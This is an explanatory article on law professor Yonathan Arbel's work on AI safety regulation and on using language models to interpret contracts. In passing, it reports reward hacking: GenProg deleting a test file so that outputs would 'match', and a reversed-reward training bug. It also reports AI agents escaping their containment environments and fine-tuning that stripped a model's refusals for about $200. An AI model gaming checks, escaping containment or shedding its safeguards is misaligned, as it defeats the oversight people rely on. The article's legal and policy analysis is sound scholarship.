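# Yonathan Arbel on Regulating AI and Using It in Law

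## Who is Yonathan Arbel, and which questions does he want lawyers to ask about AI safety?

Yonathan Arbel is a law professor at the University of Alabama who writes about how law should limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how AI changes contracts and courts. He trained in law and economics, which studies legal rules as incentives, and earned his doctorate at Harvard Law School in 2015 with a dissertation on enforcing private legal obligations. His July 2025 curriculum vitae also lists a clerkship at the Supreme Court of Israel and six years at a consulting firm he co-founded, which advised European Union institutions and national governments. He joined Alabama in 2017 and has held its William Alfred Rose chair since 2024.

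Most of his early articles concern private law, the rules for dealings between private parties, and cover consumer contracts, lending and defamation. Much of his work on AI grew out of this. "Generative Interpretation", with David Hoffman, is about using AI to read contracts. "Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers", with Shmuel Becher, is about AI tools that read them for consumers, and "Judicial Economy in the Age of AI" is about courts' limited time. "Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence", with Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin, is about his other subject, controlling the technology itself. At Alabama he leads an initiative that focuses on AI safety, according to University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies*. His affiliation may be changing. University of Alabama School of Law's *Yonathan Arbel* still listed him as holding the Rose chair in November 2026, but University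 of Miami's *Miami Law faculty at the forefront of AI governance* (2026), a September story about three Miami law professors, includes a picture with his surname in the file name.

### The 2023 workshop and its agenda

In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, to work out what law could do about society-wide risks from AI. The resulting article, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*, appeared in March 2024 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. In it, Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) argued for AI safety law, a new field of legal scholarship on large-scale harm from advanced AI to human life, limb and freedom. The article lists its eight authors alphabetically, so Arbel's name coming first doesn't indicate that he did more of the work.

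The group agreed on three points. First, AI will have significant effects across society, although the members differed on how large, of what kind and how soon. Second, its benefits come with safety concerns, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and totalitarian rule, and these concerns will probably grow as the systems become more capable and autonomous. Third, lawyers have a distinctive part to play in reducing the danger. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language, could already give detailed instructions for making explosives and chemical weapons, which the authors saw as an early warning sign.

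The third proposition needed the most defending, since a contracts scholar might reasonably think the whole matter belongs to engineers. Part of the defense is that lawyers know two kinds of tools. Ex ante rules apply before harm occurs, such as a license that a company must obtain before it sells a drug, while ex post remedies apply afterwards, such as a lawsuit by an injured patient. Ex post remedies have the advantage that nobody must predict the harm, but they work badly when the harm could exceed what the defendant can pay, which is the kind of harm the agenda is about.

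The agenda has 10 background questions and 54 more across 11 fields of law. Constitutional and administrative law has nine and national security law eight, while environmental law has only two. A legislator would meet the background questions first. Should regulation target the engineer, the company or the system? Should training or using the most advanced models require a license? Should regulators act at the stage of research, of development or of particular uses? Arbel, Tokson and Lin offer an answer to this third question in their article on systemic regulation. When should rules arrive, given that nobody knows how fast AI will progress? Kolt (2024), another of the eight, argues for preparing early, using the analogy of the COVID-19 pandemic, a rare event that proved harmful to overlook.

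Arbel and colleagues called their list of questions a preliminary reflection of a small group at a single meeting, and they offered almost no answers.

### Alignment as a principal-agent problem

Their most substantial argument concerns the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want rather than a goal that only resembles it. Arbel and colleagues regard this as another version of the principal-agent problem, which lawyers have long worked on. A principal hands a task to an agent, as shareholders do to a manager or a client does to an attorney. The agent has its own interests and usually knows more about the work, and the principal cannot write down every instruction in advance or watch every step.

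The parallel is closest where instructions are incomplete. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's share price may raise the price in ways that damage the company. Similarly, an AI system trained to maximize a score may raise the score without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. No contract covers every contingency, so contract law has developed ways of filling gaps, such as default terms and duties of good faith. The first private-law question on the list is what lessons the literature on incomplete contracts and on principals and agents holds for reward hacking and badly specified goals.

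The parallel is weaker when it comes to enforcement. A duty of loyalty works on a manager partly because a court can take the manager's money. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which has Arbel among its many authors, an AI agent (a system that plans and acts on its own toward a goal) by default lacks fear of prison, concern for reputation, dislike of litigation and a personal morality. Making AI more obedient also wouldn't stop it from helping a terrorist, because the principal-agent framework protects the principal and treats a system that does exactly what the terrorist wants as a perfectly faithful agent.

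One reply is to give AI systems something to lose. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and another of the eight, has argued with Simon Goldstein that secure property rights for AI agents would make trade with humans more attractive to them than conflict. Forethought's *Peter Salib* summarizes the reasoning, which is that the rule of law already gives corporations and states reasons to behave even when their aims diverge from everyone else's. The proposal depends on AI systems having goals stable enough for incentives to influence, and on their gaining more by trading than by taking what they want, and neither is certain. But lawmakers have an advantage with AI systems that they don't have with employees, because a developer can try to design out the bad motive. The research on law-following AI discussed below starts from that possibility.

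### Pauses, shutdowns, liability and speech

One of the three antitrust questions is whether it would be illegal for the leading AI companies to agree to stop training stronger models, for example for six months. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and competitors who jointly hold back a better product look much like a cartel. A safety motive may not be a valid defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and companies that defended a pause by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument. Narrower cooperation, such as common testing standards, is easier to defend. Cullen O'Keefe had already written about antitrust-compliant self-regulation in a 2021 article in the catalog of LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI.

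Arbel's later proposal avoids the antitrust problem. AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* summarizes an essay in which he opposes nationalizing AI and would give the government narrower powers, including a right to pause it. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between rivals, so it would not block a government order to pause. But the order would bind only companies within the government's reach. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains the usual objection that if the United States paused alone, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and then overtake them, and the danger would come from the Chinese models.

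A pause button raises another question on the list, whether an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model would be a "taking". Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A shutdown order leaves the company in possession of its model but may destroy most of its value, and courts have sometimes treated a regulation that goes that far as a taking. But in 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees without paying for their value, because they threatened nearby apple orchards. In 1952 it denied compensation to oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. A model about to cause a catastrophe resembles the cedars. The question is harder when officials only suspect that a model is dangerous and experts dispute the evidence, partly because compensation could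 run to billions of dollars, and an official who fears that bill may wait too long to order a shutdown.

Liability is the question with the largest literature. Arbel and colleagues ask how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, should assign responsibility when an AI system with no human user causes harm. An injured person normally sues for negligence, which requires showing that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If an AI agent running unattended breaks into a hospital's network, no user gave the order, and the developer may have tested the system as carefully as anyone in the industry. The victim then has nobody to hold responsible for the loss. Such cases are becoming less hypothetical. LawAI (2026) took part in a discussion of recent containment failures, in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to hold them.

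*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a law review article, identifies the need to prove negligence as one of two main gaps in current US law. According to the summary, other scholars dispute this description only at the margins but disagree much more about the proposed reforms. Some participants in the 2025 workshop suggested borrowing from employment law, where respondeat superior makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit on the job, even if the employer was careful. They thought a similar rule could give AI companies adequate incentives. Others doubted it because of insurance. If an insurer pays the damages, liability makes a company safer only where the insurer can price the risk or push the company to reduce it, and insurers seem not to have managed this in cybersecurity, a similar business.

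Another problem is that an employer's liability rests on a wrong by the employee, and an AI system without legal duties cannot commit a wrong. Courts could pretend that a human had done the act. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues for letting courts reason about AI systems in their own right instead, since the pretense may hide real differences between machines and people. With Mirit Eyal, Arbel proposes tax credits and penalties that would encourage safer development without requiring proof of fault. This proposal offers an answer to one of the agenda's five tax questions.

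Arbel and colleagues ask what limits the First Amendment places on rules about unsafe AI outputs. If a chatbot's text counts as protected speech, a law against outputs such as instructions for growing a pathogen has to meet a demanding constitutional test. In May 2025, a federal district court in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. According to Lawfare's proceedings, the court gave serious weight to the view that protected speech must come from a human who has made an expressive choice. The ruling came from a trial court at an early stage of the case, so it does not bind other courts. It fits an argument that Salib had made in an article Arbel recommends. Posting on the forum LessWrong as yonathan_arbel, Arbel describes that argument as opening the way to stronger safety regulation.

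### Federal or state law

Two of the constitutional questions concern how power is divided between the federal government and the states, and the agenda's eight co-authors came to disagree about this. Congress can preempt state law by replacing it with a federal rule or by forbidding the states to act. In 2024 Alan Rozenshtein, one of the eight, wrote an article with the policy writer Dean Ball that called for federal preemption of all state AI regulation. Kevin Frazier, another of the eight, opposed New York's RAISE Act in 2025 and also favored a ban on state AI laws. They argued that a national industry needs uniform rules, and Ball and Rozenshtein added that one state's attitude to risk may not represent the country's.

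Salib (2025), a member of the same group, answered in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a commentary that LawAI republished from Lawfare, using the RAISE Act as a test case. The bill covered developers that spend at least $100 million on training. It required them to publish a safety protocol and put in place "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster that kills more than 100 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general could sue violators for $10 million to $30 million. Frazier objected that the penalties were too small for big companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked resources, that key terms were vague and that there might be too few auditors.

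Salib granted most of these objections but denied that they mattered much. He argued that every statute has vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget, so the same objections would defeat any law. He added that a first state law creates no patchwork and that later states could copy it. The ban then before Congress would have lasted ten years, and the administration was openly hostile to AI safety rules, so he thought the practical alternative to RAISE was no regulation.

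That last point was the strongest, because it compared the bill with the available alternatives. Later events support Salib's position, at least a little. The Senate struck the ban from the bill in July 2025, and both California and New York enacted safety laws for frontier AI by the end of the year. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, quote wording common to the two statutes on AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. We would expect shared wording if states copy each other. The other side can point to the number of state bills. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, nearly double the year before, of which almost 150 became law. But the count includes bills on deepfakes and biased decision systems as well as rogue AI, and it gives little indication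 of how many of these laws burden the developers of the largest models.

### CLAIR and the programs that followed

The agenda was also meant to recruit scholars. It announced the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where they could discuss drafts and find colleagues. Arbel founded the center and co-directs it, with Salib as executive co-director, and he reports raising $500,000 for it from philanthropic donors. Early on, Arbel, Salib and Frazier planned a symposium on AI safety at a leading law review, believing that a prestigious venue would make the subject respectable among law professors. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, backed a grant for travel and hotels through the funding platform Manifund, but Manifund replied that a rush of year-end grants had used up the money.

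This work also has a base at the University of Alabama School of Law, where Arbel lists a first roundtable on AI safety in 2025. The school's *Law Visiting Professorship* advertises a fellowship under him, preferably starting in the 2026–27 academic year, for a junior scholar who would help define the new field. Its suggested research areas, from antitrust to the criminal law of autonomous systems, closely follow the agenda's headings. Arbel and Salib also gave an introductory talk to students at Harvard. The announcement, Harvard Law School's *Law for Large-Scale AI Risk* (2025), set aside time for questions about careers.

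Most of the agenda's questions are about how to govern the people and companies that build AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose that AI agents themselves should refuse illegal orders and refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. They prefer law to a list of moral values because legislatures have democratic legitimacy, statutes are more precise than moral principles, and courts can settle disputes about the law's meaning. The case is strongest for AI agents working for the government. Officials enjoy immunities and may receive pardons, so lawsuits after the fact restrain them less than they restrain private companies. An AI agent that refused unlawful orders would provide a safeguard before the law is broken.

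More than 40 scholars met at Cambridge in August 2025, where Arbel shared a session with Salib on AI systems as holders of rights and duties. Some scholars worried that giving AI systems legal duties would draw attention away from their developers. Others objected that duties without any rights are unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether a system broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal.

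Legal alignment is the broader program. Kolt and colleagues would use legal rules as a standard for AI behavior, methods of legal interpretation as a guide when instructions are unclear, and legal concepts as a model for building trust and cooperation. Noam Kolt also helped write the 2024 agenda, and both begin from the principal-agent problem, but this overlap is poor evidence of Arbel's influence. For the principal-agent parallel, Kolt and colleagues cite work by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield from 2018, five years before the San Francisco workshop. They cite Arbel's work on systemic regulation when introducing their field, but as an example of regulating those who develop and deploy AI, which they treat as separate from legal alignment.

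## Should law regulate AI itself or only its uses?

Most laws about dangerous products govern how people use them. Speed limits apply to drivers, and tobacco laws restrict marketing to children. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Arizona State Law Journal in 2024, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that the law should regulate AI as a technology, including its research and development, as well as its uses. They call this approach systemic regulation.

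### Risks from wide use and from misalignment

Some of the risks come from wide deployment, even when each system does what its owner wants. A hiring program that learns from past hires may mark down women, as Amazon's did. If most employers use similar programs, an applicant who fails at one firm will probably fail at the others, and her rejections become data for the next program. Arbel and colleagues make a similar point about voice-cloning fraud, which costs its victims money but does wider harm by making people stop trusting phone and video calls from anyone. AI also harms politics, because 10,000 objections to a bill mean little once one person can generate them in a minute or two. In the longer term, Arbel and colleagues worry about mass unemployment, autonomous weapons and surveillance that helps dictators suppress opposition.

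Other risks come from the systems themselves, because of the alignment problem. The article's best illustration is GenProg, an automatic software repair program that met its researchers' goals as stated but not as intended. When they asked it to improve a sorting program, it made the program return an empty list, which is always in order. When they asked it to fix faults in a program's internet communication, it cut the connection. When they told it to make outputs match those in a test file, it deleted the file.

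Arbel and colleagues, like the Lawfare agenda, compare this problem with an incomplete contract. A homeowner who asks for a white house also wants clear windows, an unpainted floor and cat, and nontoxic paint. A human painter fills most of these gaps with common sense, which GenProg lacked. Arbel and colleagues think more careful instructions probably won't solve the problem, because a more capable system has more ways to reach the stated goal, including ways nobody thought to forbid. For example, an Oxford professor's train system avoided collisions by never letting the trains move.

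These were small programs. The authors also acknowledged that they had little evidence of AI systems seeking power. The fear that AI systems will do so is based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and self-preservation are useful for almost any goal. The containment failures of 2026 are closer to what the authors feared than any example they could cite when they wrote.

### Four reasons to go beyond uses

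In 2023 Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate only the applications of AI, such as credit decisions and job screening. This approach has merit because the same model may be harmless in a word processor and dangerous in a hospital. Agencies that already supervise banks or hospitals also know those businesses and can see the harm they are supposed to prevent. Britain took this approach in 2023, when it told existing regulators to apply general principles such as safety and fairness in their own fields.

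Arbel and colleagues call IBM's position myopic. The first of their four reasons is that some risks are inherent in the technology wherever it is used. This is true of misalignment but less convincing for some of their other examples. They say that sorting people by historical data inherently discriminates, yet an employer still makes the hiring decision, and employment law can regulate that employer. They also count job losses as inherent in capable AI, but an approval process would save jobs only if regulators rejected systems for being useful enough to replace workers.

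The second reason is that writing a separate law for every risk would be slow and would leave gaps, whereas a single review before release could catch several problems together. But the reviewers would need to know about discrimination, privacy, cybersecurity and biology, so some of the efficiency would be lost.

The third and strongest reason is that people may use a general-purpose system in ways its developer never intended, and nobody can recall it once copies circulate. The article opens with an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a Meta language model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model refused to help someone obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers then spent about $200 on further training that removed its safeguards, after which it gave step-by-step advice. The authors concede that the recipe is not the hardest part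 of making a bioweapon. Still, a law against bioterrorism doesn't stop someone willing to break it, and the best time to prevent such tampering is before the developer releases the model.

Finally, the authors want systemic regulation to act as a catch-all for harms nobody foresees. This is only partly persuasive, because examiners cannot test for a harm they cannot foresee. But a standing agency could act when the harm appears, without waiting for a new statute.

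Arbel and colleagues reject the choice between worrying about AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and worrying about long-term catastrophe. Critics of AI had split over this choice, with some on each side accusing the other of causing a distraction. A law that requires screening for discrimination gives regulators a process that they can later extend to more dangerous systems. Fear of catastrophe attracts money and supporters who would not have campaigned about privacy. Arbel and colleagues are right that a legislature can pass both sorts of law, but they say less about how one agency with one budget would then decide which risk its staff will examine.

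### The maximin argument

Arbel and colleagues think that regulating AI passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, as regulating nuclear power does. They also draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to argue that when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes and one outcome is catastrophic, the better rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

| Policy | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
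|---|---|---|
| Leave AI unregulated | +100 | −1,000 |
| Regulate AI | +60 | −50 |

Maximin favors regulation here however unlikely the bad outcome is, because a worst case of −50 is better than one of −1,000. Expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability, can give a different answer. If *p* is the chance of the bad outcome, leaving AI unregulated is worth 100 − 1,100*p* and regulating it is worth 60 − 110*p*. Regulation is therefore better only when *p* exceeds 40/990, or about 4%. At 1%, leaving AI unregulated is worth 89 and regulating it about 59. At 10%, the values are −10 and 49.

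The choice of decision rule matters most when catastrophe is unlikely. The authors think a large-scale AI calamity is unlikely and an existential catastrophe even less likely, but they cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more. With these payoffs, anyone who accepts that figure has reason to favor regulation without maximin. The payoffs also depend on regulation working. If a foreign developer could still cause the catastrophe, the worst case would be −1,000 in both rows, and maximin would not favor either option.

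The main objection to caution is that it gives up benefits. Arbel and his coauthors reply that many of these benefits bring harms, such as growth that comes with joblessness, and that regulation is not a ban. The point about bans is a good one, because regulation short of a ban gives up fewer benefits. But the point about harms does little to answer the loss of earlier disease diagnosis, which they list among the benefits. They also reply that avoiding extinction can justify giving up enormous gains, because human existence is already valuable and people will keep innovating without super-capable AI. That is a reason to accept maximin for extinction, but it doesn't settle how small a risk has to be before we may ignore it.

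Another reply is that governments could relax the rules if humanity needed AI against an asteroid or a pandemic. This is the weakest of the four, because relaxing the rules wouldn't supply a system that nobody had built. The authors raise this problem in a footnote and answer that a marginal gain in preparedness cannot justify avoiding all regulation. That is reasonable but doesn't solve the problem. The last and best reply is that we have a moral duty to err on the side of caution, especially since later generations can still choose to speed up. Unlike a delay, extinction is permanent, which is a reason for caution under expected value too. But a delay would also harm people if faster progress would have cured their diseases.

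In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a rival strategy to avoid the trade-off. Governments would avoid overregulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Taxpayers would bear the cost, and AI companies would bear almost none. Using the numbers above, this would keep nearly all of the +100 and avoid most of the −1,000, provided that a warning comes in time and the government acts on it. Arbel and colleagues would doubt that a warning will come in time, since they think some errors in development may be impossible to fix afterwards.

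### Licenses, prohibitions and lawsuits

Their program for the United States has seven principles. Regulation should be systemic, require approval in advance, and fit with international rules without waiting for them. It should promote alignment research, through grants and perhaps by making AI companies fund some of it. It should use varied methods, so that the failure of one is not fatal, and at least block the most obvious routes to harm. It should also leave a role for the states.

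Approval in advance is the most demanding of these. A company could need a license before it developed a new AI system or used one in a new context, and oversight would cover the system's architecture, objectives, training, testing and deployment. To show why training matters, the authors describe an accident at OpenAI. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers slept, so the model learned to produce the text that human reviewers rated worst, which was sexually explicit. The researchers noticed only after training had finished. Rules on uses would not have applied, because nobody had used the model yet.

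The problem with the proposal is that it is so broad. The authors set no threshold of size or cost, so a small company adapting an existing model for dentists might need the same permission as OpenAI. They say a licensing agency could let low-risk, valuable uses through, but someone would still have to sort the applications.

They would consider banning some kinds of AI outright, including systems that repeatedly improve themselves, rewrite their own code, act with great autonomy or control many physical tools. They also want caution about open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Smaller, vetted models could stay open because they help outside researchers, but regulators might restrict publication of other models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. An American restriction would not stop a foreign company from publishing its own models' weights.

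The states' role is to experiment. Several states and cities restricted facial recognition surveillance before Congress acted, and the authors expect other governments to learn from such attempts. A federal ban on state AI laws, which divided the group behind the Lawfare agenda, would end most of this experimentation.

Arbel and colleagues don't rely on lawsuits alone, because lawsuits come after the harm, but they value them partly as an early warning. An injured person can sue without persuading a legislature to act, and the filing brings a dangerous system to public notice. The prospect of damages also gives developers a reason to test more carefully. But Arbel and colleagues want courts to be very cautious about putting details of a model's design, training or even some of its outputs in public filings, since others could copy them. This caution weakens the early warning, because outsiders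 may need the sealed material to recognize the same fault elsewhere.

### Five international tools

Rules in one country don't bind developers in another, so the authors look for precedents in international law. Their first tool combines transparency with secrecy. The Biosafety Clearing-House, established by a treaty in 2000, lets countries share information about genetically modified organisms, and an AI registry could do the same while keeping sensitive details for regulators. The second tool, harmonization, makes national rules more alike, as the World Health Organization does with model standards for medicines. The third, technology assessment, gives governments a common set of facts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes safety assessments of modified crops that many regulators read, although national rules still differ a good deal.

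The other tools are non-binding soft law and binding hard law. The Helsinki guidelines on medical research began in 1964 as soft law, but journals now refuse studies that break them. For hard law, the authors discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for inspecting AI systems. They admit that the fit is poor, because inspectors can detect nuclear material, whereas AI development leaves fewer physical traces and private companies do much of it.

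The precedents show that countries can cooperate when they want to trade or do research together. They are less reassuring about rival countries, the case that matters most here. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats a strong version of this objection, that a moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The objection is much weaker against registries and shared standards, which are useful even if some countries stay out.

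### The law in late 2026

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that law instead regulate the large companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The rules would apply to any company that spent enough on AI research, and could cover its security and its internal use of unreleased models as well as its products. This approach would spare the small company with the dental software. It would also cover the period before release, when rules on uses have little to apply to. But it would miss a small group that modifies a powerful open model, as in the influenza experiment.

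Governments have since tried parts of all three approaches. Arbel and colleagues wrote while the European Union was still adopting its AI Act, which they criticized for exempting military systems and doing little about misalignment or self-improvement. The Act sorts many systems by use, but it also has rules for general-purpose models whatever their use. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). These rules regulate the technology in Arbel and colleagues' sense, except perhaps at the research stage. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models beyond its reach, according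 to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

The US government chose voluntary commitments by companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Arbel and colleagues had expected little from such arrangements because they thought companies racing to be first would seldom find voluntary guidelines worth following. They also thought industry programs work better alongside mandatory rules. Wheeler takes a similar view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Auditors improve on a bare promise because someone outside the company examines its conduct, but a company that ignores them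 breaks only a voluntary commitment.

Neither the European powers nor the accord requires companies to get a license before training a model, so the most ambitious part of the 2024 proposal has not been adopted. The concern about self-improving AI has held up better. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, describes a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. A speed limit is milder than a prohibition, but it applies during development, which is when Arbel and colleagues wanted the law to intervene.

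### Rewards and a pause button

Arbel's own recent proposals are gentler. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026), an essay from April, proposes four kinds of incentive that would reward companies for safety instead of penalizing them for its absence. Arbel points to Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, and let competitors use it.

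The most developed proposal is a tax credit for safety research, which he and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal set out in "Racing to Safety". Their model is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies already had money, and the credit changed where they spent it. Arbel thinks AI companies need a similar incentive. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and delivered 1% to 2%. The main difficulty is telling safety research from ordinary work on making models better. Arbel replies that elaborate schemes to divert a modest credit would be irrational for companies that already invest heavily in capabilities. But a company could claim the credit without an elaborate scheme, by relabeling work it already planned to do, so the proposal depends heavily on the audits that he and Eyal recommend.

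The second incentive would go to customers. A business might get, say, a 10% tax credit on its use of a certified system. Foreign developers would then have to meet the standard to compete for American buyers, as foreign appliance makers did with energy efficiency. Third, the government could guarantee a market for safer companies by giving them priority in its purchasing. Patent rules could also let a company earn modest royalties on a safety technique while competitors adopted it.

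The fourth incentive is prestige, such as a presidential medal and a public ranking. Arbel cites a workplace safety program whose members display a flag and have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. That figure probably overstates the program's effect, because safe workplaces are most likely to apply and qualify.

The right to pause AI, which Arbel prefers to nationalization, is a more forceful power. According to AI Frontiers, his essay "Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button" proposes this right and taxation as ways to address problems from inequality to catastrophic risk. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) discusses a plan by Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz to tax AI companies without taking them over. The largest companies would pay a new tax in stock, giving a public trust part of their value and limited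 governance powers.

Opponents of government control share Arbel's dislike of nationalization. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies would concentrate on pleasing politicians. A pause button poses some of the same danger, because an official who can halt a company's main product has great influence over that company.

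Arbel seems mostly to have adapted to politics since 2024 rather than changed his mind. He writes that there is little appetite in Washington for mandates, and he presents incentives as groundwork for them. Safety practices that companies develop for a reward could later define the reasonable care that negligence law requires. Subsidies for alignment research were already among the seven principles, and his idea of a right to pause AI suggests that he has not given up on compulsion.

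One part of the argument seems to have changed. In 2024 he and his co-authors wanted licensing to begin while much about AI remained uncertain. In 2026 he stresses that nobody yet knows which safety standards to require, and a licensing agency would need them to decide whom to refuse. He wrote this before the midterm elections, which have weakened his political premise. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress, although he favors a light touch. But he points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, and a tax credit is more likely to survive one than a licensing requirement.

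## Can a language model tell a court what a contract means?

Arbel also writes about the use of AI within the legal system, and much of that work concerns contracts. When two parties fight over a contract, the court tries to work out what they meant when they signed it. Neither party is a reliable witness by then, because each has a reason to remember the version that helps their case. In *Generative Interpretation*, Arbel and Hoffman (2024) propose a method of the same name, in which judges use LLMs to help estimate what the parties meant. They offer it as a way out of an old dispute about which evidence a court should consider.

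### Textualism and contextualism

Textualists keep to the words of the contract and interpret them using dictionaries and canons, which are traditional rules of thumb about how people use language. New York's courts are the leading example. The approach is cheap, and it lets companies predict how a court will read what they write. But it can shut out the best evidence. In *Smith v. Citicorp*, a couple borrowed against their home at 13.99% interest, a rate that was legal only for revolving credit, which a borrower can draw on repeatedly. Two Citicorp employees swore that the company had never intended to allow repeated borrowing. The Alabama Supreme Court ignored their statements because they lay outside the contract.

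Contextualists, whose heyday was in California in the 1960s, would admit that evidence, along with negotiations and trade customs, because they care most about accuracy. But each side then pays for witnesses who favor it, and even a clear contract may not settle the matter. In *Trident Center v. Connecticut General*, borrowers wanted to repay a $56 million loan early after interest rates fell, although the note said they had no right to. Judge Kozinski sent the case back so the borrowers could offer outside evidence, but complained that under California's rule no contract was safe from such an attack. The lender then won without a trial.

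Both camps also depend on judges' sense of language, which is less representative than judges believe. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which judges overestimated how many people, and how many other judges, shared their reading of a contract. An LLM could provide a check on that confidence. It can also read dozens of pages of outside evidence almost as cheaply as it reads the contract, so a court could admit some context without the usual expense, which is the middle path Arbel and Hoffman have in mind. They think it matters most to people who can't afford contract litigation, so they ask only that the method be good enough for ordinary cases.

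The savings are limited because somebody still has to find the evidence, and an LLM cannot tell whether a witness is lying. Arbel and Hoffman accept that questions of credibility would remain.

### The Hurricane Katrina test

When the New Orleans levees failed during Hurricane Katrina, policyholders claimed on insurance that excluded damage from "flood". With tens of billions of dollars at stake, they argued that the word might not cover water released by human negligence, in this case by the Army Corps of Engineers. In 2007 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that "flood" unambiguously meant any inundation, whatever its cause, so the exclusion applied. The court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and two canons of interpretation, but critics still accused it of favoring business.

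Arbel and Hoffman tested the court's reading with ten embedding models, which turn text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and give similar vectors to texts that people use in similar ways. They fed each model the exclusion clause and a list of other phrases. Some phrases described natural causes of flooding, some described human causes, and two unrelated ones, "police" and "tears of joy", served as checks. They then measured the cosine distance between the clause's vector *a* and each phrase's vector *b*, which is 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). This distance is zero when the vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. They rescaled each model's distances and averaged them.

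The results showed no gap between natural and human causes. The two check phrases were farther from the clause than "heavy rainfall" or "severe storm", as they should have been. Arbel and Hoffman took this as inexpensive, objective support for the Fifth Circuit. It also counted against Louisiana courts that had decided water from a burst main was not a flood.

The test's main weakness is that it measures how related two phrases are, and closely related words, such as "drought" and "flood", can mean very different things. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that phrases can be related in many ways, and that a judge must still decide how close is close enough. They also found the method fragile, so they averaged the results of ten models.

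*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) showed that the result depended on two technical choices that the article had not discussed. Its authors reran the article's published code, for about $50, and changed both choices. The first was the point from which to compare the directions of vectors. Two vectors can look close together from one point and far apart from another, as two buildings can from different streets. The second was the rescaling, which set each model's nearest phrase to 0 and its farthest to 1. If three phrases have distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the middle one scores 0.125. If the farthest phrase were at 0.4 instead, the middle one would score 0.5, though its own distance had not changed. The irrelevant check phrases therefore affected how close the relevant ones looked.

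| Viewpoint | Rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as in the original | Original | Natural and human causes mixed, which supports the court |
| From the exclusion clause | Original | Fails the check with unrelated phrases |
| Neutral, as in the original | Simpler | Inconclusive |
| From the exclusion clause | Simpler | Natural and human causes largely separate, which reverses the finding |

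These results follow the article's text, although a caption swaps the first and last. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that a judge would have no principled way to choose among the four versions and might not know there was a choice, though they don't call the original choices unreasonable. Averaging ten models doesn't solve the problem, because all ten go through the same rescaling.

### Ambiguity, gaps and outside evidence

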